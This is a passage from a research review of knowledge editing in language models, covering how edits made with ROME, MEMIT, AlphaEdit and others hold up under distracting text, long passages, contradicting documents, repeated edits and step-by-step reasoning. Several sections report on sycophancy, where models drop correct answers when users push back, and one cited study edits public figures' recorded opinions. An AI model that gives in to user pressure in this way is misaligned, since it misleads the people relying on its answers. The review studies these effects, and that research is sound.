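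Blocking attention gives more direct evidence about causes. Kukreja and colleagues put irrelevant text before the question in unedited models. When they blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to that text in all the middle-layer heads, the right answer's score barely improved. Replacing those heads' outputs with the ones they produce without the text recovered 41–90% of the loss. Much of the damage had therefore reached the heads by some route other than direct attention from that position to the irrelevant text. On other tasks, however, blocking about ten chosen heads, roughly 1% of the total, recovered 57% of the lost accuracy, so an average over every head could easily hide the influence of a few.

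Park and colleagues did not block attention on CHED. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports a related test on edited models, where switching off attention heads that carried the old answer partly stopped it from returning.

### How closely CHED resembles real conversation

Park and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate from 1 to 5 how naturally the original fact, with its old answer, followed each distracting sentence. The average was 3.4, with 4.57 for sentences naming the subject, 3.33 for those with a word linked to the old answer, and 2.75 for those naming the new answer. They expected the last score to be low because the new answer has little to do with the original fact, and they attribute the modest scores for linked words to their choice of rare words. GPT-4o mini also wrote the sentences, so its ratings may be too high.

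Some of the sentences are odd. One edit changes the origin of the band Anaal Nathrakh from Birmingham to Philadelphia, and one of the entities linked to Birmingham is a person called Yvonne Mosquito. GPT-4o mini wrote that she "first appeared in various documentaries discussing tropical diseases", apparently because of her surname.

More natural text might distract a model more. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), all 31 unedited models tested were more likely to repeat a false claim about a capital city when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated on it, with a median increase in probability of 19 percentage points. However, that passage asserted a wrong answer, while CHED's linked-word sentences usually make no claim about the edited fact.

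Other features of CHED probably make it a harsher test than a typical single remark. Park and colleagues chose words for their power to distract, and the linked words that people use more often did little harm. But CHED tests only one sentence at a time, while a real conversation about Tim Cook could mention Apple products in every message.

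## Do edits last through long documents, conversations and a doubting user?

A few hundred words of text before the question weaken most edits, and a user's objection can weaken them even more. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested both on Llama-2-7B-chat in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. MEMIT edits succeeded 99.9% of the time on the edit prompt alone. Success fell to 81.2% after a passage about the subject and to 24.2% after the user expressed doubt.

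### Passages and dialogues

Ma and colleagues took 2,000 facts from CounterFact and tested one edit at a time. They put four kinds of text before the question:

- about 300 words from the subject's Wikipedia article, minus the old answer
- the same passage, with one about a random other subject in front of it
- a dialogue of three to five turns about the subject, which a language model wrote from the article
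- that dialogue with an unrelated exchange, such as a hotel booking, at a random point

They also made the question harder. For example, one edit changes the language of the Dehkhoda Dictionary from Persian to Russian, using the prompt "The language of Dehkhoda Dictionary is". The pronoun version of this prompt is "The language of it is", and the fill-in-the-blank version puts the gap in the middle of a long sentence about the dictionary's readers.

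The table shows how often the output contained the new answer and, after the slash, how often it contained the old one. Some outputs contained both answers and others neither.

| Text before the question | Question | IKE (%) | SERAC (%) | MEMIT (%) | ROME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Edit prompt | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| None | Fill in the blank | 97.8 / 16.8 | 1.4 / 28.6 | 73.4 / 5.5 | 66.7 / 8.1 |
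| Passage | Edit prompt | 93.2 / 8.2 | 70.9 / 9.8 | 81.2 / 14.5 | 55.7 / 26.3 |
| Irrelevant passage, then passage | Edit prompt | 98.3 / 5.0 | 42.2 / 13.9 | 79.9 / 12.0 | 51.7 / 20.8 |
| Passage | Pronoun | 83.5 / 8.7 | 5.3 / 43.4 | 39.6 / 27.3 | 21.3 / 34.9 |
| Dialogue | Edit prompt | 93.6 / 7.4 | 69.8 / 9.5 | 81.6 / 9.7 | 56.7 / 20.0 |
| Dialogue | Fill in the blank | 79.4 / 16.3 | 0.6 / 28.0 | 51.0 / 13.3 | 33.2 / 21.4 |
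| Dialogue | Pronoun | 89.5 / 8.1 | 9.2 / 32.8 | 44.7 / 15.4 | 27.1 / 22.7 |
| Dialogue with unrelated exchange | Edit prompt | 93.4 / 6.7 | 48.8 / 11.2 | 80.5 / 8.3 | 58.1 / 18.0 |
| User's doubt | Edit prompt | 1.3 / 49.3 | 9.0 / 40.8 | 24.2 / 33.9 | 16.9 / 40.7 |

MEND started lower, at 55.6% on the edit prompt, and fell to 13.7% after the passage. KN, an editor that changes individual neurons, almost never worked.

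Adding an irrelevant passage lowered ROME's score by only 4 more points and MEMIT's by only 1, so at this length the related material and the form of the question caused most of the drop. The related material often contained clues to the old answer. For example, the passage about the Dehkhoda Dictionary no longer contained the word "Persian", but it still gave the publisher as Tehran University Press. A model that answers "Persian" may be making a sensible inference from the text.

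ROME and MEMIT do much worse when a pronoun replaces the subject's name, probably because their edits take effect at the name, which now appears only in the earlier text. SERAC's classifier usually failed to match fill-in-the-blank questions to the stored edit, so the unedited model answered them. Ma and colleagues tested FT-M on 1,000 facts. It still succeeded 90.6% of the time after the passage and 85.7% with a pronoun, but they did not check whether it also gave the new answer to questions the edit should not affect.

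The passages lowered scores more in some other settings. In Llama-2-13B-chat, MEMIT's score fell from 85.8% to 55.9%. On zsRE questions with the 7B model, MEMIT's score fell from 92.5% to 40.3%, and ROME's fell from 95.9% to 20.9%. Edits sometimes failed without the model returning to the old answer. After a dialogue, a model edited with ROME gave the new answer to 15.1% of the zsRE questions and the old answer to only 0.8%.

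Edits that updated GPT-J with real changes between 2021 and 2023 held up fairly well. After a passage, ROME edits still succeeded 84.4% of the time and MEMIT edits 80.2%.

Ma and colleagues also ran live conversations, in which the user can follow up on what the model says. They tested 50 successful MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, one at a time. GPT-4 played the user for up to five turns, approaching each edited fact through related topics and then returning to it. In 38% of the chats the model went back to the old answer, and in another 22% it withdrew the new answer without settling on either. After one edit made Richard Dawkins the author of the Stephen King novel *Misery*, the model mentioned that Dawkins is a biologist and then contradicted itself about who wrote the book.

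Human annotators found obvious falsehoods in 78% of these chats, including claims that real people were fictional. Ma and colleagues report only one matching chat with an unedited model, so the edits may not have caused all of these falsehoods. The instructions to GPT-4 also suggested a closing question that named both answers, which could have prompted some reversions.

### Well-known and obscure facts

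Edits to well-known facts are less robust. Ma and colleagues ranked CounterFact subjects by monthly visits to their Wikipedia pages and by number of Wikidata links. Success on the edit prompt stayed high even for the best-known subjects, but success on paraphrases was lower. For the most visited subjects, paraphrase success was about 14 points below average with ROME and 11 with MEMIT. For the most linked, it was about 21 and 13 points below.

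Unedited models also recall well-known facts more reliably, which may explain why these facts are harder to replace. Many facts in the benchmarks are obscure. Even with worked examples in the prompt, the unedited Llama-2-7B-chat gave only 57% of CounterFact's old answers. Subjects in CounterFact and zsRE typically have hundreds of page views a month, compared with tens of thousands for subjects in two ordinary question-answering datasets. Benchmark scores may therefore overstate how well edits hold up for the facts people are most likely to ask about. Ma and colleagues tested the effect of popularity only on paraphrases, though, so it is unclear whether well-known old answers also return more often in conversation.

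### When the user objects

Ma and colleagues wrote two prompts that raise doubt, both starting with the model's new answer. In the first, the user says this contradicts their understanding, insists on a different answer and asks the model to rethink. In the second, the user is "pretty sure" of the old answer and asks for confirmation. The second prompt also includes a pre-written reply in which the model agrees and apologises, so the model only has to fill in the answer.

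The second prompt is a poor test of persuasion because the old answer is already in the text and the model appears to have conceded, so repeating that answer is the natural way to continue. The first prompt can favor the new answer, because the input contains it and, as *SAKE* (2025) notes, the prompt often makes models repeat the input. *SAKE* presents an activation-steering method that withstood both prompts better than ROME or in-context editing.

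Ma and colleagues give a single figure for the two prompts together. Across all editors and both models, the old answer appeared at most 49.3% of the time under doubt. If the figure is an average, it is consistent with the second prompt almost always bringing back the old answer and the first almost never doing so.

Of the editors in the table, IKE held up best in long passages, but only 1.3% of its edits survived when the user expressed doubt. The 13B model gave the new answer 58.7% of the time after MEMIT edits and 44.8% after ROME edits, more than twice the 7B model's rates, but the old answer appeared about as often in both models.

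Models also change their answers about unedited facts under pressure. *PARROT* (2025) reports that manipulation cut GPT-4's accuracy from 72.1% to 18.3%, but GPT-4.1's only from 78.0% to 76.0%. Among smaller models, Qwen 2.5-1.5B adopted the false answer 94.0% of the time and Qwen 2.5-14B 35.9%. Showing that edited facts are especially fragile would require testing unedited facts in the same model under the same pressure. Ma and colleagues give one example of an unedited model keeping its answer but do not measure how often this happens.

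The edit seems to remain in the model after the user objects. When Ma and colleagues had a ROME-edited model first work out which fact the prompt was about, its success rate when the user expressed doubt rose from 16.9% to 75.5%. The instructions for this step included an example almost identical to the first doubt prompt, so the gain may not extend to other objections.

### Ten rounds of doubt

HalluEditBench, a benchmark from Huang and colleagues, repeats the user's objection for up to ten turns. Its edits replace false answers with true ones, so a user who objects to a successful edit is wrong. After the original question, the user tells the model that its answer was wrong and asks a yes-or-no question about the edited fact, for example whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. The score for each turn is the share of "Yes" replies.

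Huang and colleagues found that how well edits survived repeated doubt depended heavily on the underlying model. On Llama-2-7B, all seven editors' scores dropped sharply over successive turns. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, ROME and MEMIT stayed almost level at a fairly high score. GRACE and a version of in-context editing that supplies only the new fact did poorly. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, also did poorly, even though it changes the weights.

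The level scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each question names the new answer, so a model that said "Yes" to everything would score 100%. A model that copied its previous reply would also produce a level score. Sticking to the new answer doesn't show that a model has understood the fact either, since Liu and colleagues found that edited models often give that answer even when the prompt contains "not".

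A falling score can also have more than one cause. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) used about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven leading models to compare the same exchanges with and without an objection. Pressure shifted yes/no answers toward "no", which complicated comparisons between models. On HalluEditBench, a shift like this would look like a lost edit, and it could explain part of the drop on Llama-2-7B.

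A further problem arises when an edit fails on the original question, because the user's objection is then justified and a later "Yes" corrects the mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that giving in and self-correction behave like one tendency to change the answer when models have too little room to reason, but like separate tendencies when models can reply in full. HalluEditBench requires a one-word answer, so its results may not distinguish the two.

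A better yes/no test would also include a question about the old answer. A model that retained the new fact should answer "Yes" to El Cerro del Aripo and "No" to Pierrepont Hill in the same conversation. Asking an unedited model the same questions would show how much of any change came from the pressure alone.

Tests also need to vary the wording of the objection. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises sycophancy benchmarks for fixing the number of turns, the content of the objection and whether the user names an answer. Ma and colleagues' test differs from HalluEditBench in all three, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

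### Challenging an edited opinion

Open-ended replies show more clearly whether a model has dropped an edit. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) edited the recorded positions of American public figures. One edit makes Donald Trump a supporter of unrestricted abortion rights. GPT-4.1 scored each reply 0 if it did not state the new position or backed away from it, 1 if it stated the position without good evidence, and 2 if it supported the position with consistent evidence, whether or not that evidence was true.

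After standard edits, models mostly gave a bare statement of the new position. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROME's score fell from 0.99 on the original question to 0.91 when the user opened by calling the old position well documented and asking why the model said otherwise. FT-M's score fell from 1.00 to 0.48.

Cao and colleagues then strengthened the edits. They had the edited model invent evidence for the new position, and edited the model again with the position and the evidence together. On 200 examples, they followed the original question with two challenges:

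| Model | Editor, with added evidence | Original question | First challenge | Second challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ROME | 1.71 | 0.65 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FT-M | 1.92 | 0.31 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | ROME | 1.84 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | FT-M | 1.92 | 1.01 | 0.51 |

The score combines the position with the quality of the evidence, so it doesn't directly show how often the model gave in. A score of 0.65 means that between 35% and 68% of the replies abandoned the new position. Llama's scores of zero, however, clearly mean that it had abandoned the new position essentially every time by the second challenge.

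This contrasts sharply with the steady scores on HalluEditBench, where a Llama-3 model kept saying "Yes" for ten turns. But Cao and colleagues' user names the true, old position, while the user in HalluEditBench only rejects the model's answer and then names the edited answer. Cao and colleagues suggest that the edits fail because the methods compute them from single questions without any challenge, and that the model's tendency to agree with users may contribute. They did not test whether an unedited model gives in to equally insistent false claims, which would help separate the two causes.

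### Does the edit last through a whole article?

A model can also stop applying an edit in text it generates. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) had edited models write two separate articles, one about the edited subject and one about something closely related. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the second article is about the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower. Each prompt lists topics to cover, such as the city and country, so the model can hardly avoid the edited fact.

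A small language model, trained on ratings from GPT-4 and people, scored the articles from 1 to 7. These are the averages for Llama-2-7B-chat on edits from CounterFact and zsRE:

| Editor | Subject article reflects the edit | Related article does not contradict it | Subject article keeps other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
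| MEND | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

ROME and MEMIT usually carried the edit into the subject's own article, but less often into the related one. GPT-4, with the new fact in its prompt, did much better on the related article, scoring 5.1. ROME and MEMIT also changed many other facts. Some of these changes were correct, since a tower moved to Rome is no longer in France, but the model often changed more than the edit required. After one MEMIT edit gave the French writer Paul Guimard a Russian birthplace, the article described a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s.

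Sometimes the old answer returned almost immediately. One article said that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did. In another case, one of the two articles described a pair of people as cousins and the other said they were married to each other. Rosati and colleagues found these examples among the lowest-rated articles, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

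The ratings don't show that frequency either. ROME and MEMIT scored at least 6.3 out of 7 for avoiding contradictions within an article, but the human raters agreed on this measure no more than expected by chance. They agreed more on whether an article reflected the edit.

Scores on the standard tests correlated only weakly (0.10 to 0.17) with how well the articles reflected the edit, and hardly at all with whether the articles kept other facts or avoided contradictions.

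### How far the tests go

Later tests have used inputs that are shorter or only slightly longer. *EAMET* (2025) put 5 to 200 tokens before 200 edited CounterFact facts. Across that range, MEMIT's success fell from 84.75% to 66.50% on Llama-2-7B and from 94.2% to 82.25% on DeepSeek-7B, but by only about 4 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Tests that put random text before locate-then-edit prompts go up to 512 tokens.

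*DocMEdit* (2025) uses a different task, in which the model has to produce an updated version of a document. In the shortest group, with lengths up to 512, MEMIT and fine-tuning did worse than the unedited model, while in-context editing helped. Almost every method failed on the longest documents. The model could fail because it lost the edit or because rewriting a long text is difficult, so these failures are weak evidence of how long an edited fact lasts.

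The longest inputs used in these studies for questions about an edited fact are Ma and colleagues' paired passages, at roughly 600 words, while Llama-3.1-8B accepts about 128,000 tokens. None of the studies tested an edited fact after a whole book, or after a hundred-turn conversation in which its subject kept coming up.

The tests of persuasion have a similar gap. Users contradict the model, express confidence or mention press coverage, but they never give an actual argument. A user could point out that Tim Cook presents Apple's new products every year, or ask the edited model why he would do that while working for Amazon. Researchers have tried harder challenges on facts implanted with synthetic documents, but not in the tests of ROME, MEMIT and in-context editing described here.

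## What happens when a document in the prompt contradicts the edit?

An edited model usually returns to the old answer when the prompt contains a passage supporting it. Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and then had the model choose between the old and new answers. It chose the new answer 79.4% of the time when given only the question, but 5.9% of the time after a short passage supporting the old answer. The unedited model chose the new answer more often after the same passages, 14.0% of the time.

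### What a good response would look like

Suppose Tim Cook leaves Apple for Amazon, and someone edits a model so that it names Amazon as his employer. The model should still answer "Amazon" when the prompt contains an outdated article that names Apple, a false one that names Google, or an irrelevant document such as a soup recipe. But if a newer, reliable article reports that Cook has since left Amazon, the edit is out of date and the model should follow the article. The model therefore shouldn't ignore every document that contradicts the edit. If it follows all of them, though, the edit achieves little, because a search engine will keep finding old pages.

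*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) points out that a model should follow a document when the user asks for an answer based on it, and resist it when the user asks for an answer from the model's own knowledge. When the prompt contains one document and no such instruction, the document's coherence and assertiveness best predict whether models follow it. When a model commits to an answer before seeing a contrary document, the best predictor is how strongly and how often it was exposed to the fact in training. An edited fact may be at a disadvantage in that second case, since the model might have been exposed to it only through the edit.

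Unedited models don't treat documents consistently either. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes a 2021 experiment in which seven models ignored a contradicting document about 47% of the time, and *Memory vs. Context?* describes 2024 work in which the coherence of the evidence strongly affected how models responded. A test of edited models therefore needs an unedited model for comparison, and Gu and colleagues included one.

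### Choosing between the old and new answers

In their self-assessment test, Gu and colleagues use zsRE questions that the unedited model answers incorrectly, so each edit corrects an error. For example, the unedited model names "Aubert" as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, which the astronomer John Russell Hind discovered. After the edit, they give the model the question with both names as options, and it must reply with a letter. A second version adds an "uncertain" option. They use the term "surface compliance" for cases where the model writes the new answer when answering freely but does not choose it from the list.

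| Editor | Writes the new answer (%) | Chooses the new answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 |

If both columns cover the same edits, subtraction gives a surface compliance rate of at least 31% for RLEdit, at least 21% for UltraEdit, and between zero and 21% for AlphaEdit. RLEdit had made the new answer thousands of times as probable as the old one in free writing, yet the model chose it only 8 percentage points more often than before the edit. AlphaEdit clearly changed the model's choices, but it also disturbed the probabilities of unrelated answers more than the other two editors did, and the edited model's scores on general tests fell steadily as the number of edits grew to 20,000.

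Gu and colleagues also write that models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the new answer less often than the unedited model. The percentages above show the opposite: 41.9% for RLEdit and 37.3% for UltraEdit, against 33.7% for the unedited model. Gu and colleagues base the claim on a bar chart without printed values and connect it with a surge in "uncertain" replies, so it probably describes the version with the extra option. In that version, the model may choose the new answer less often because it declines to choose, not because it goes back to the old answer.

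### Four kinds of passage

To see how documents affect the choice, Gu and colleagues put passages of about 60 words before the question:

| Passage | Author | Example for 14 Irene |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the old answer | The unedited model | Describes a radioactive isotope that Aubert discovered |
| Supports the new answer | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Describes Hind's discovery of the asteroid in 1851 |
| Irrelevant | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Describes a country estate in the Scottish Borders |
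| Supports a third answer | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Credits the astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding |

A separate model checked that each passage supported the answer it was supposed to support, and agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 samples. These are the shares of questions on which the model chose the new answer:

| Editor | No passage (%) | Irrelevant (%) | For old answer (%) | For new answer (%) | For third answer (%) |
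|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 17.6 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4 | 69.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 41.9 | 21.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 37.3 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

AlphaEdit's model followed the passages more than the unedited model did, whichever of the two answers they supported. Its higher starting point can't explain why it ended below the unedited model after passages for the old answer. These passages were also unusually persuasive because Gu and colleagues kept a question only if the unedited model repeated its old answer when given its own passage.

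They conclude that editing makes models more sensitive to evidence for either answer, even when the edit has mostly failed. The table doesn't support this for evidence in favour of the new answer, which raised the unedited model's score by 55 points, more than any edited model's. The conclusion is based on separate plots that cover only edits where writing and choosing disagreed, and the paper is inconsistent about which of those edits it plotted.

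When the passages were irrelevant, AlphaEdit's model lost 10 points, but the unedited model's score nearly halved. This is odd, because a passage about a Scottish estate gives no reason to choose Aubert over Hind. Perhaps distraction makes a model fall back on its most familiar answer. The order of the options could also matter. The published prompt lists the old answer first, so any text that makes the model more likely to choose "A" would look like a return to that answer.

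Results for passages that support a third answer are harder to interpret because that answer isn't one of the options. After reading that Harding discovered 14 Irene, the model still has to pick Aubert or Hind. AlphaEdit's 53.6% is close to what guessing would give, and we can't tell from it how often the model accepted Harding. Gu and colleagues describe a "cognitive deadlock", in which models increasingly choose "uncertain" when that option is available. That seems reasonable when the document contradicts both of the other options.

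None of this tests whether a model can recognise an outdated document. The instructions for writing the passages ruled out citing sources, and the sample passages have no publication date. The passages for the old answer are mostly false, not outdated, because the old answers were always wrong. The model also had little reason to reject a passage that contradicted the edit, because the prompt told it to use "the given information and your own knowledge" without specifying which took priority.

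### How much a multiple-choice reply reveals

Language models often change their answer when the same options appear in a different order. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) rotated the four options in questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer on 54.7% of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 31.2%. Both are closely related to the models that Gu and colleagues edited, although Gu and colleagues' test has only two or three options, which gives a model fewer chances to change its answer.

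Gu and colleagues checked for order effects in the unedited Llama, which chose the new answer 40.7% of the time when that answer came first and 38.4% when it came second. But similar averages can hide changes on individual questions. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering, its accuracy became nearly the same wherever the right option stood, yet its answer still changed with the order on 53% of questions. Such changes matter because surface compliance is judged separately for each edit. A model that always replies "A" would count as surface-compliant if the old answer were listed first and as successfully edited if the new one were.

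Edited facts may be especially prone to such flips, because a weak edit could leave the old and new answers close in probability. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and found that answers flipped mostly where the two leading options were close. Given one question that flipped and one that didn't, the one that flipped typically had the smaller gap 85% of the time. Asking every question in both orders, and reporting separately the ones where the choice changed, would show how many cases of surface compliance are really near-ties.

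In another of Gu and colleagues' checks, adding the "uncertain" option raised how often the unedited model chose the new answer from about 40% to about 50%. This is harder to explain, because an extra option should draw choices away from the other two. Unless that percentage leaves out the "uncertain" replies, the model's choices did not simply reflect a fixed preference.

Still, order effects and near-ties would tend to pull scores toward 50%. They can't easily raise a model's score from 33.7% to 79.4%, so AlphaEdit almost certainly did affect the choices. The main uncertainty is what RLEdit's and UltraEdit's low scores mean.

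Unedited models also give inconsistent answers in this way. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B is most likely to complete "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit", but answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. Ordinary fine-tuning can create the same kind of split. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) used it to teach eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on sentences giving a different answer. The models stopped writing the old answer, but they accepted both answers when asked to check each one separately.

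Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which never stated that the old answer was wrong. The usual edit doesn't state that either. If an edited model treats both answers as correct, small details of the prompt could decide which one it gives when it has to choose between them.

Gu and colleagues used no model larger than 8 billion parameters, partly because RLEdit needs almost 80 GB of memory at that size. Davidson and colleagues found the same acceptance of both answers in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and a weaker version in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked whether a song held a particular position in the Billboard Hot 100 in a particular week. The models were worse at rejecting a wrong song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. This could be leftover knowledge of a superseded fact or confusion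 about dates.

### Editing the same fact again

Facts change more than once, so Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts twice more. The second round replaced the true answers with false ones, for example naming Harding as the discoverer of 14 Irene, and the third restored the true answers. The table shows how often the model chose the latest round's answer. In the second round, the third answer that some passages support is the true one.

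| Round and editor | No passage (%) | Irrelevant (%) | For old answer (%) | For new answer (%) | For third answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, AlphaEdit | 56.6 | 28.0 | 7.5 | 93.8 | 47.6 |
| Second, RLEdit | 8.4 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 87.4 | 18.1 |
| Second, UltraEdit | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 85.8 | 15.1 |
| Third, AlphaEdit | 56.8 | 64.6 | 13.5 | 96.0 | 60.8 |
| Third, RLEdit | 27.8 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 89.7 | 27.0 |
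| Third, UltraEdit | 34.2 | 17.2 | 14.6 | 88.8 | 30.4 |

Gu and colleagues infer from the low second-round scores that implanted facts are more brittle than those from the original training. But the second-round edits were also harder to make, because the unedited model already chose the true answers a third of the time and presumably favored the false ones less. Making the false edits in a fresh copy of the model would show how much of the drop comes from re-editing.

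In the third round, no editor regained its first-round score on prompts without a passage. AlphaEdit reached 56.8% instead of 79.4%, and RLEdit ended below the unedited model. Gu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that conflicting edits leave residues that permanently make the memory less reversible. But each model had received 3,000 edits by then, and large numbers of edits damage models even when the edits don't conflict. A control with 2,000 intervening edits to other facts would separate the two explanations.

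AlphaEdit's other third-round scores are also hard to explain by permanent damage. Adding an irrelevant passage raised its score to 64.6%, within 5 points of the first round. With passages supporting a third answer, it scored 60.8%, up from 53.6% in the first round. Much of the restored fact was therefore still available, whatever lowered the score on the question alone.

Other work supports a narrower concern about repeated updates. *DocMEdit* reports that fine-tuning, MEMIT and in-context editing all did worse when a later set of real-world updates contradicted an earlier one, although the unedited model also did worse because the task used older documents. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) finds that undoing edits by making new ones tends to harm the edits that should stay, especially when there are many to undo. Its method, which weakens selected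 components of the weight change, preserves them better. Restoring the original answer may be easier. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), a single mask over the weights undid about 70% of edits it had not been trained on.

### Documents about facts that nobody edited

Editing can also change how a model treats documents on other subjects. In an experiment from September 2026, researchers made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one after another, and then tested it on facts that the edits had not targeted. They gave the model a passage contradicting one of these facts and measured how strongly it favoured its remembered answer over the passage's answer. They used the same question, passage and pair of answers before and after editing.

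With a cautious form of LoRA, the model's MMLU score stayed at 62.75%. But the spread of its preferences between memory and document shrank by 36%, which means it distinguished less sharply between cases where it should rely on its memory and those where it should rely on the document. Its confidence also became less reliable. Among the quarter of decisions it was most confident about, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

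Several controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. The average error over all possible confidence cutoffs rose by 10.7 percentage points after the LoRA edits, but by only 0.5 points after random weight changes of the same overall size. Much larger random changes, which cut the MMLU score to 37%, raised the error by 8.8 points. MEMIT edits raised the error by 10.2 points with MMLU still at 60.5%. The effect also appeared in Mistral-7B, on zsRE questions, with reworded questions, and on facts whose relations did not occur in the edits, though some of these checks used only 66 to 196 facts.

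The LoRA edits left the MMLU score unchanged, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, roughly tripled from 9.8 to 29.0, so general damage to the model may explain some of the harm. The MEMIT result is stronger evidence because the harm was about as large while perplexity rose only to 11.5. No single layer's share of the MEMIT update reproduced the effect, but leaving out any one layer's share removed about half of it. In a question-answering system with a fixed search component, accuracy fell from 59% to about 46%.

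Gu and colleagues also tested their models after 1,000 accumulated edits, and they used only passages about the edited facts. The AlphaEdit model's unusually strong tendency to follow contrary passages may therefore come partly from a change in how it handles documents in general, rather than from weakness in the particular edit. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could give the same model passages that contradict facts it was never edited on, or test each edit in a fresh copy of the model.

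## Does step-by-step reasoning bring the old fact back?

Step-by-step reasoning can bring the old fact back, but nobody has a good measure of how often it does. This is because most tests count only correct final answers, and a model can get the final answer wrong without returning to the old fact.

### Where Apple comes back

A model that reasons before answering writes intermediate statements and bases its answer on them. Each statement can recall a related fact that nobody edited. Suppose someone asks an edited model for the city where Tim Cook's employer has its headquarters. The reasoning might go like this:

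1. Tim Cook became chief executive in 2011, succeeding Steve Jobs.
2. Jobs had co-founded the company in 1976.
3. That company is Apple, so Cook works for Apple. (The old answer returns here.)
4. Apple has its headquarters in Cupertino.

Steps 1 and 2 would still be true if Cook had moved to Amazon, so a precise edit should not change them, but they easily lead the model back to Apple. Reasoning can also protect an edit, because a model that starts with "Tim Cook works for Amazon" can base every later step on the new answer. In Ma and colleagues' tests, ROME edits held up far better when a user expressed doubt if the model first identified which fact the prompt was about.

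A model can keep the edit and still name the wrong city. For example, it might write that Cook works for Amazon but then place Amazon in Portland. A model that answers "Cupertino" straight away is harder to classify. It may have recalled Apple without writing it down, or it may have learned a direct link between Cook and Cupertino that the edit didn't change.

### Early evidence from multi-step questions

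Researchers noticed the problem before reasoning models became common. In *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) suspected that traces of the old fact survive an edit and resurface when the model answers questions that depend on it. For example, if an edit changes the US president from Obama to Biden, the model should also change its answer for the president's wife from Michelle to Jill.

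Researchers made ROME edits to GPT-J and asked it questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that each combine several facts. For each edit, they took the model's raw score for the old answer, subtracted the average score of all possible next tokens and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. The higher this "Retain Score" was, the more often the model gave the old final answer and the less often it gave the right one.

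This is only a correlation. Some MQuAKE items change several facts, and Zhang and colleagues added up the scores for all the changed facts in an item, so a high total may partly reflect a harder item. Better evidence comes from their editor, KELE, which suppresses the old answer while adding the new one. It improved multi-step accuracy on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL.

### Can the old fact still be deduced?

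In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) look for facts from which a model can infer an old answer. They start with one fact, such as that Harry Potter's school is Hogwarts, and have the unedited model answer a question about it step by step. The model then splits its reasoning into separate facts, and people remove the wrong ones and add any that are missing. Each new fact leads to further questions, and the facts collected this way form a graph. Any path of up to five steps from Harry Potter to Hogwarts becomes a test chain. In one such chain, Harry belongs to Gryffindor, and Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts.

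After an edit, the test measures each link separately. Suppose the unedited model always gave both answers in the Gryffindor chain, and the edited model gives "Gryffindor" 80% of the time and "Hogwarts" every time. Multiplying the rates gives 0.8, so the chain keeps 80% of its original strength. The overall score, Indirect Fact Recovery, is the weighted average of this ratio over all chains. A chain of *n* steps has a weight of 1/√*n*, so a four-step chain counts half as much as a direct question.

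In a case study, Baser and colleagues used AlphaEdit to move Harry Potter from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another wizarding school, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The edit had perfect efficacy, but 80 of the 100 chains still led to Hogwarts. Recovery was 20% for the direct question, 81% for two-step chains and 40% for five-step chains. The paper reports 78% overall, but applying its formula to the scores for each length gives about 63%.

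The full benchmark has 1,406 chains. RECT and PRUNE in this table are weight editors designed to limit the side effects of an edit. Preservation measures how well the model keeps the facts in the graph that are not directly about the edited subject:

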